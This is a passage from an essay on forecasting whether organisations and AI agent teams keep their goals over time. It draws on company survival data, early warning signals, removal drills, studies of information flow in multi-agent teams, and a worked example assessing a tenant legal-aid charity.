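A useful forecast also has to outperform a simple baseline, as the one-agent model did in the voting simulation. The baseline here gives every group the same probability of keeping its goals, equal to the share of similar groups that kept theirs in the past. The donor learns nothing about this particular charity from a method that does no better than the baseline.

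### Old companies and young ones

The largest records of how long groups last concern companies. In *The mortality of companies* (2015), Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues examined 26,561 companies that traded on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. They measured each company's lifespan from when it first reported sales in a financial database to when it stopped. Half of a typical cohort stopped reporting sales within about ten years, whatever their industry.

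The death rate hardly depended on a company's age. If a constant share of the survivors dies each year, at a rate λ, the fraction left after t years is e^(−λt). With λ at 0.07, about half are left after ten years and a quarter after twenty. A company that has traded for forty years is then no more likely to last another ten years than one that has traded for five. Some earlier researchers had argued that young firms die more often because they lack skills and contacts, and others that firms are safest at first, while their starting capital lasts. Still others expected old firms to suffer as their rules accumulate or their markets change. Daepp and colleagues found some sign that firms are safer at first, but they measured age from when a company joined the stock market, so they couldn't see the firms that failed before then.

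A constant death rate limits how well any permanent trait can predict survival. If half of all companies had a 2% chance of dying each year and the other half 12%, the average death rate would start at 7% but fall to about 3% after twenty years, because nearly nine-tenths of the survivors would belong to the safer half. Daepp and colleagues found no such fall. Either companies don't differ very much in lasting robustness, or their advantages wear off. However, companies that were larger when they joined the market tended to last longer, and the fitted curves suggest that more firms may reach a great age than a constant rate would predict.

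Studying only groups that failed also makes groups seem frailer than they are. When Daepp and colleagues considered only companies that had died by the end of the period, half were gone after seven years, but when they included companies still trading, the time for half to disappear rose to between ten and twelve years.

These records don't include goals. Mergers and acquisitions caused 45% of the deaths, while bankruptcy and liquidation together caused 8%, and a company that merges may go on doing the same work under another name. A company can also change its work entirely and still count as a survivor in a database of sales reports. Berkshire Hathaway made textiles when Warren Buffett took control of it in 1965. It closed its last mill twenty years later and is now a holding company with large insurance businesses.

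### Slower and slower recovery

Another method is to look for signs that a group is weakening now, whatever its age. Suppose about 40 people come to a volunteer group's weekly meeting. After an outbreak of flu, only 25 come, but attendance is back to normal within a fortnight. Two years later, a similar outbreak reduces attendance by the same amount, but recovery takes four months. Scientists call this critical slowing down. Some systems take longer and longer to recover from small shocks as they approach a point where they can't recover at all.

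Kuehn, Martens and Romero (2013), in *Critical Transitions in Social Network Activity*, give a simple equation for it:

dx/dt = μ − x²

Here x is the group's activity, measured against a baseline so that it can be negative, and μ is the support that keeps the activity up. When μ is positive, x has a resting level at √μ. If x is slightly higher, the right-hand side is negative and x falls, and if x is slightly lower, it rises. But if x drops below −√μ, it keeps falling. As μ shrinks, the resting level and this threshold move closer together, and they meet when μ reaches zero. Once μ is negative, x falls from any starting value.

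Near the resting level, a small deviation shrinks in proportion to e^(−2√μ·t). If small random shocks keep arriving, slower recovery makes successive measurements more similar (their autocorrelation rises). It also lets the effects of the shocks accumulate, so the measurements spread out more (their variance rises).

| Support (μ) | Time for a deviation to halve | Correlation between measurements one time unit apart | Variance, compared with μ = 1 |
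|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 3.5 | 0.82 | 10 |

This approach is attractive because an observer could rely on a long enough series of attendance figures without knowing why support is shrinking, or even what that support consists of.

Kuehn and colleagues looked for rising variability and autocorrelation in 477 million Twitter messages from the second half of 2009. Both increased in the use of hashtags for Halloween, Thanksgiving and Christmas before each holiday. But everyone knew when the holidays would be, and people were already talking about them. The researchers present this only as a first step and leave open whether such signals precede events whose dates aren't known in advance.

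Archaeologists have studied whether societies lose resilience before they break down. *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* reports that Pueblo societies did, and names three forces that hold an established way of life in place: an elite that profits from it, people's reluctance to abandon what they have invested in, and the difficulty of disagreeing with a majority. *Early Warning Signals of Social Transformation* looked for warning signs in the sizes and locations of more than 2,500 dwellings in the US Southwest, although the finds fall into rather few periods. Cosmos' *societal collapse can be foretold if you see the early warning signs* describes similar work on Neolithic Europe, where population records show that recovery slowed before a collapse.

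All three studied societies whose fate was already known. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 groups will collapse this year, and that a warning signal appears in 80% of those and in 20% of the rest. A historian who examines only the 50 collapses will find the signal in 40 of them, which makes it look like a strong predictor. But the signal also appears in 190 groups that don't collapse, so a group with the signal has only a 17% chance of collapsing. That is more than three times the average, so the signal is useful, but most groups that show it will not collapse.

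*Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) shows that simulated systems that collapsed purely by chance often had the same rising trends in early warning signals as systems approaching a tipping point. A run of bad luck long enough to ruin a healthy group moves it steadily in one direction, which can look like slower recovery from disturbances. Selecting groups because they collapsed also selects for these runs of bad luck.

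A fairer test has to include groups that survived. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, published by Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues in November 2026, reports such a test on honeybee colonies, which can collapse within a year or two of infestation by mites and the virus they carry. The researchers first checked that the theory applies, using a standard model in which a healthy colony shrinks as its foragers die faster, until at a critical death rate it can no longer sustain itself. Recovery does slow down as the colony nears that rate. The researchers then simulated colonies to see how much data an observer would need. A record of 10,000 days, more than 27 years, could reveal the signals, but monitoring that is practical for beekeepers is usually too short or too sparse.

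Finally, they used temperature records from real hives. The expected trends appeared, but they barely distinguished the colonies that collapsed from those that survived. A simple fall in average temperature did slightly better, but still poorly. Bees are a favourable case, because a beekeeper can put a thermometer in a hive and take readings all day. Few human groups produce a record like that, and it's hard to say what to measure if we care about a group's goal. For a charity, it might be the share of staff time each week that goes to its founding purpose.

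The method also assumes a gradual decline. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013) point out in *Early warning signals* that some systems shift suddenly without slowing down first, and others slow down without shifting. No trend in last month's figures could have predicted a founder's death in a car crash. It still seems plausible that a group that recovers slowly from small absences would cope badly with a large one, but Proverbio and colleagues did not test this. They tested whether a declining colony shows detectable warning signs.

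### Taking members away on purpose

A group can test how well it handles failure by staging a small one. American bank regulators have long recommended that employees in sensitive posts take two consecutive weeks off each year. This is meant to expose frauds that need daily attention, but it also shows whether anyone else can do the job. Netflix wrote a program that shuts down the company's servers at random during working hours, so that engineers find weak points while they are at their desks.

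Removing members is much more informative than watching them, because it distinguishes those who look important from those whose absence does harm. The macaque experiment showed that three males mattered in ways that counting fights on ordinary days could not have established. Removal can also reveal dependence on someone like Alice at Gentoo.

However, a few successful drills are only weak evidence that a group's failure rate is low. If each absence has a probability p of causing a failure, the chance of getting through n drills without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Twenty successful drills are therefore consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a failure rate of nearly 14%. To show that the rate is below 1%, a group would need about 300 successes in a row. Few organisations could run that many drills with people, but a developer could run them overnight with copies of a team of AI agents.

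Drills also leave out some of the stress of a real loss. When the drill is a manager's two-week holiday, her colleagues can phone her and know she will return, so they put off hard decisions and nobody fights for her job. Drills usually remove one person at a time, while a shared cause can remove several at once. Some stresses are also too harmful to impose as a test, such as withholding everyone's wages for three months to see who turns to looting.

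Computer simulations can remove any combination of members, but Schweitzer and colleagues object that simulations which only delete points from a network leave out the group's ability to respond. In such a simulation, Gentoo would still be fragmented years after losing Alice, whereas the real group reconnected its members over several years.

An organisation can test whether its goal persists only by replacing members, not just removing them, and then seeing how the newcomers act when the goal is inconvenient. A lifeboat station could wait until half its crew were recent recruits, then stage a distress call on a stormy night from a boat that plainly couldn't pay. If the crew launch, that is better evidence than any number of questionnaire answers. But it is only one test, and a crew that suspects a drill may behave better than usual.

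### Finding where the information gets lost

A removal test shows that a group fails, but not why. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, 2026) offers a way to diagnose failing teams of AI agents by checking four places where information can go wrong between its arrival and the group's decision. The information may never reach the members who need it. The group may accept false reports, or count one rumour as five independent reports. Its shared records may go out of date, or members may distort them for their own benefit. Or the records may be right but in a form that the decision-maker can't use.

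Han tested the failure to share information by giving agents sixteen cards, each with one clue about which of twelve answers was correct. No agent saw enough cards to work out the answer. In one design, each agent copied out its cards, a program checked the copies against the originals, and a final agent used the combined table to choose an answer.

| Agents and cards | Average share of decisive clues in the table | Correct answers |
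|---|---|---|
| Three agents with two cards each | 36% | 26% |
| Three agents with four cards each | 76% | 96% |
| Four agents with four different cards each | 100% | 100% |

With all the clues in the table, a team running on a small model beat a model almost nine times its size by 58 percentage points. The larger model had the same cards and the same number of calls, but not the checked table.

Han pairs each remedy with a version in which the supposed cause can't operate. For example, if a team does better because a program checks the content of its reports, the benefit should disappear when the program checks only their format. This guards against crediting a new procedure for a benefit that came from extra time to think.

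This kind of diagnosis can support a forecast, although Han didn't test one by removing agents. If one of the four agents with different cards drops out, the other three still hold twelve cards, so they should do about as well as the three-agent team that answered correctly 96% of the time. If two more leave, only four cards remain, and the group should do very badly. Anyone with the software could check this in an afternoon. A similar forecast for a human office would start from a list of what each person knows.

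The results on incentives are less certain. In a simulation where some members could profit from false reports, auditing one report in ten raised the group's accuracy from 26.5% to 53.5%. When audits couldn't establish whether a report was false, none of four levels of punishment made any difference. But the simulated members were simple. When Han gave language models the same opportunity, they reported honestly in all 2,400 decisions, so the experiment couldn't test whether audits restrain them.

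A diagnosis can also go out of date, because a rule that once held a group together may become unnecessary when better members replace weaker ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6, no longer one of the strongest models, gained nothing from the added procedures in any of the three settings where Han tested it, since it could do the same work from the raw material.

In *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) think people still design AI teams by trial and error. They propose dividing a team's score by the best score a single agent could get with the same resources. A ratio above 1 means the members gain by working together. Measuring the ratio before and after a member is replaced would reveal some damage that the raw score doesn't show. If it fell from 1.2 to 0.9, the team might still be getting most answers right, but only because it was using so many resources. Like Han's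 accuracy figures, though, the ratio measures how well a team does a task that somebody else has set.

### Why groups are harder to forecast than bridges

An engineer knows how many cars a bridge should carry per hour, so damage and recovery are easy to measure. Schweitzer and colleagues argue that a collective has no such reference state. People join and leave all the time, the work changes, and disturbances come in every size, with no clear line between an ordinary week and a crisis. Members also adjust continuously, so recovery isn't a separate stage after the shock.

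This is a strong objection to measuring a group against its own past structure. It is weaker against measuring the group by its goal, since a sea rescue group can reorganise completely and still rescue people. But measuring by the goal requires someone to write it down, and many groups have never agreed on one. Schweitzer and colleagues describe how the head of a large Swiss telecommunications company, when asked about its long-term goal, said it was to still be in the market in five years, which is a goal that survival statistics do measure.

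Groups also harm themselves by adapting, as Gentoo did by relying on Alice. A forecaster who looked at response times would have rated Gentoo more likely to stay coherent every month until she left. Forecasts can also change what a group does. If a warning about Alice had persuaded the project to train a second person, her departure would have caused little disruption and the warning would have looked like a false alarm. Global Tipping Points' *Early warning signals in social-ecological systems* (2023) notes that real false alarms about famine and peak oil left the public distrustful of later warnings.

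Good preparation can also mislead a forecaster. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle study an imaginary forest on a grid of 32 by 32 squares. Sparks land more often in one corner than elsewhere, and each spark burns every tree connected to the one it hits. A planner who knows where sparks tend to fall arranges the trees to leave as many as possible, on average, after a fire. The resulting forest is dense, with firebreaks separating many small plots in the dangerous corner and a few large ones in the safe areas. On average, trees still cover more than 90% of the grid after a fire. But a single tree growing in a firebreak lets fire through, and if sparks start to fall where the planner didn't expect them, the large plots burn.

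Suppose a forest has 1,000 trees in its western half and 1,000 in its eastern half, and a planner can build enough firebreaks to divide it into twelve plots. Each fire burns one plot. If 90% of fires start in the west, the best plan is to make nine plots there and three in the east.

| Plots | Average loss if 90% of fires start in the west | Average loss if 90% start in the east |
|---|---|---|
| Nine west, three east | 133 trees | 311 trees |
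| Six west, six east | 167 trees | 167 trees |

When fires follow the expected pattern, the tuned forest loses a fifth fewer trees than the even one, but if the pattern reverses, it loses almost twice as many. A forecaster who had only records from ordinary years would prefer the tuned forest, and would be wrong once the pattern reversed. An organisation that has arranged cover for every resignation, because people resign every year, may be similarly vulnerable if a court freezes its bank account.

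Carlson and Doyle (2002), in *Complexity and robustness*, go further, arguing that robustness and fragility are inevitably intertwined in complex systems. The forest example supports a weaker claim. With a fixed number of firebreaks, protecting one half exposes the other, but a planner who can use eighteen plots as firebreaks can protect both halves better than either plan in the table. Carlson and Doyle also say that engineers commonly accept less than the highest yield to make a system safer. They say their model isn't a realistic picture of any particular system, and a group, unlike a forest, can move its own firebreaks. Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks*, found a similar tradeoff in networks whose parts respond in proportion to their inputs. This result is more general but still doesn't cover most of what people do.

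### Assessing a charity with ten employees

Suppose a foundation asks an assessor whether a charity that gives free legal advice to tenants facing eviction will still be doing so in three years. She first defines what would count as a yes. In the third year, the charity must take at least 200 of these cases free of charge, and they must make up at least four-fifths of its work. It is allowed six months to recover from any disturbance.

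She then looks at where the goal is recorded. The charter mentions only "housing justice", which could justify almost any activity. The handbook is clearer, and nobody can open a case in the database without entering the date of the eviction notice. This requirement is encouraging because AI teams did better when software enforced the rules they inherited. But that evidence concerns working rules rather than goals, and people can enter a false date. Nobody at the charity compares a sample of cases with the handbook, so she suggests doing this twice a year.

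If each of the ten has a 20% chance of leaving in a given year, and they decide independently, four or more will leave in about 12% of years. In those years, newcomers would learn the work mostly from other newcomers. The 20% is a guess from the charity's short history, and the evidence that rapid turnover weakens a group's habits comes mainly from laboratory groups that had nothing at stake.

Departures are probably not independent, because one city grant pays six of the ten salaries. If the city withdrew it, those six people would probably leave together, which would be a common-cause failure. The assessor can predict this without an experiment, but still has to estimate how likely the city is to withdraw the grant, and settles on 5% a year after talking to two councillors.

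The grant also gives the charity a reason to favour quick cases, because the city pays for each case closed and a letter about a broken boiler takes much less time than an eviction. The histories of Michels's party officials and the TVA suggest that such incentives can change an organisation's goals, but each is a single case, and historians dispute the TVA account. In Han's simulation, occasional audits helped only when the auditor could tell true reports from false ones. An auditor can check a closed eviction case against its court papers.

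Finally, she asks who the charity couldn't do without. One employee, Ruth, reads every request for help and decides who takes it. When Ruth was ill for two weeks last winter, nobody else opened a new case. Dependence on one person is the best-supported item on the list. The study of Gentoo describes the same arrangement in detail, and the surveys of open-source projects suggest that it is very common, at least among programmers.

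To combine these findings, the assessor gives Ruth the same 20% chance of leaving each year as everyone else and puts her own judgement in the third column.

| What happens within three years | Probability | Chance that the goal is kept | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city withdraws the grant | 14% | 40% | 6% |
| The grant continues but Ruth leaves | 42% | 80% | 33% |
| The grant continues and Ruth stays | 44% | 95% | 42% |
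| Total | 100% | | 81% |

The 81% total is less exact than it looks. It drops to 73% if the charity has a 60% chance of coping without Ruth instead of 80%. It is also probably too high, because the table leaves out four people resigning at once, a quarrel on the board and everything the assessor hasn't thought of. The figures in the third column don't come from studies, because hardly anyone has recorded whether groups kept their goals after losing a grant or a key employee.

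The calculation is more reliable for comparing remedies. Training a deputy for Ruth might raise the charity's chance of coping without her from 80% to 90%. Finding another funder might raise its chance of surviving the loss of the grant from 40% to 70%. On these figures, either change alone would raise the total to about 85%. Training a deputy takes a few weeks, while finding a funder may take years, so the charity should start with the deputy.

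In three years the foundation will know whether the charity kept its goal, but this one result will hardly test the forecast, since an 81% chance allows for either outcome. If the foundation assessed a hundred charities this way, it could check whether about 80% of those given a similar chance kept their goals, and whether the assessor did better than someone who gave every charity the same number. For either check, it would have to keep every assessor's definition of the goal on file and not let the charities revise it.
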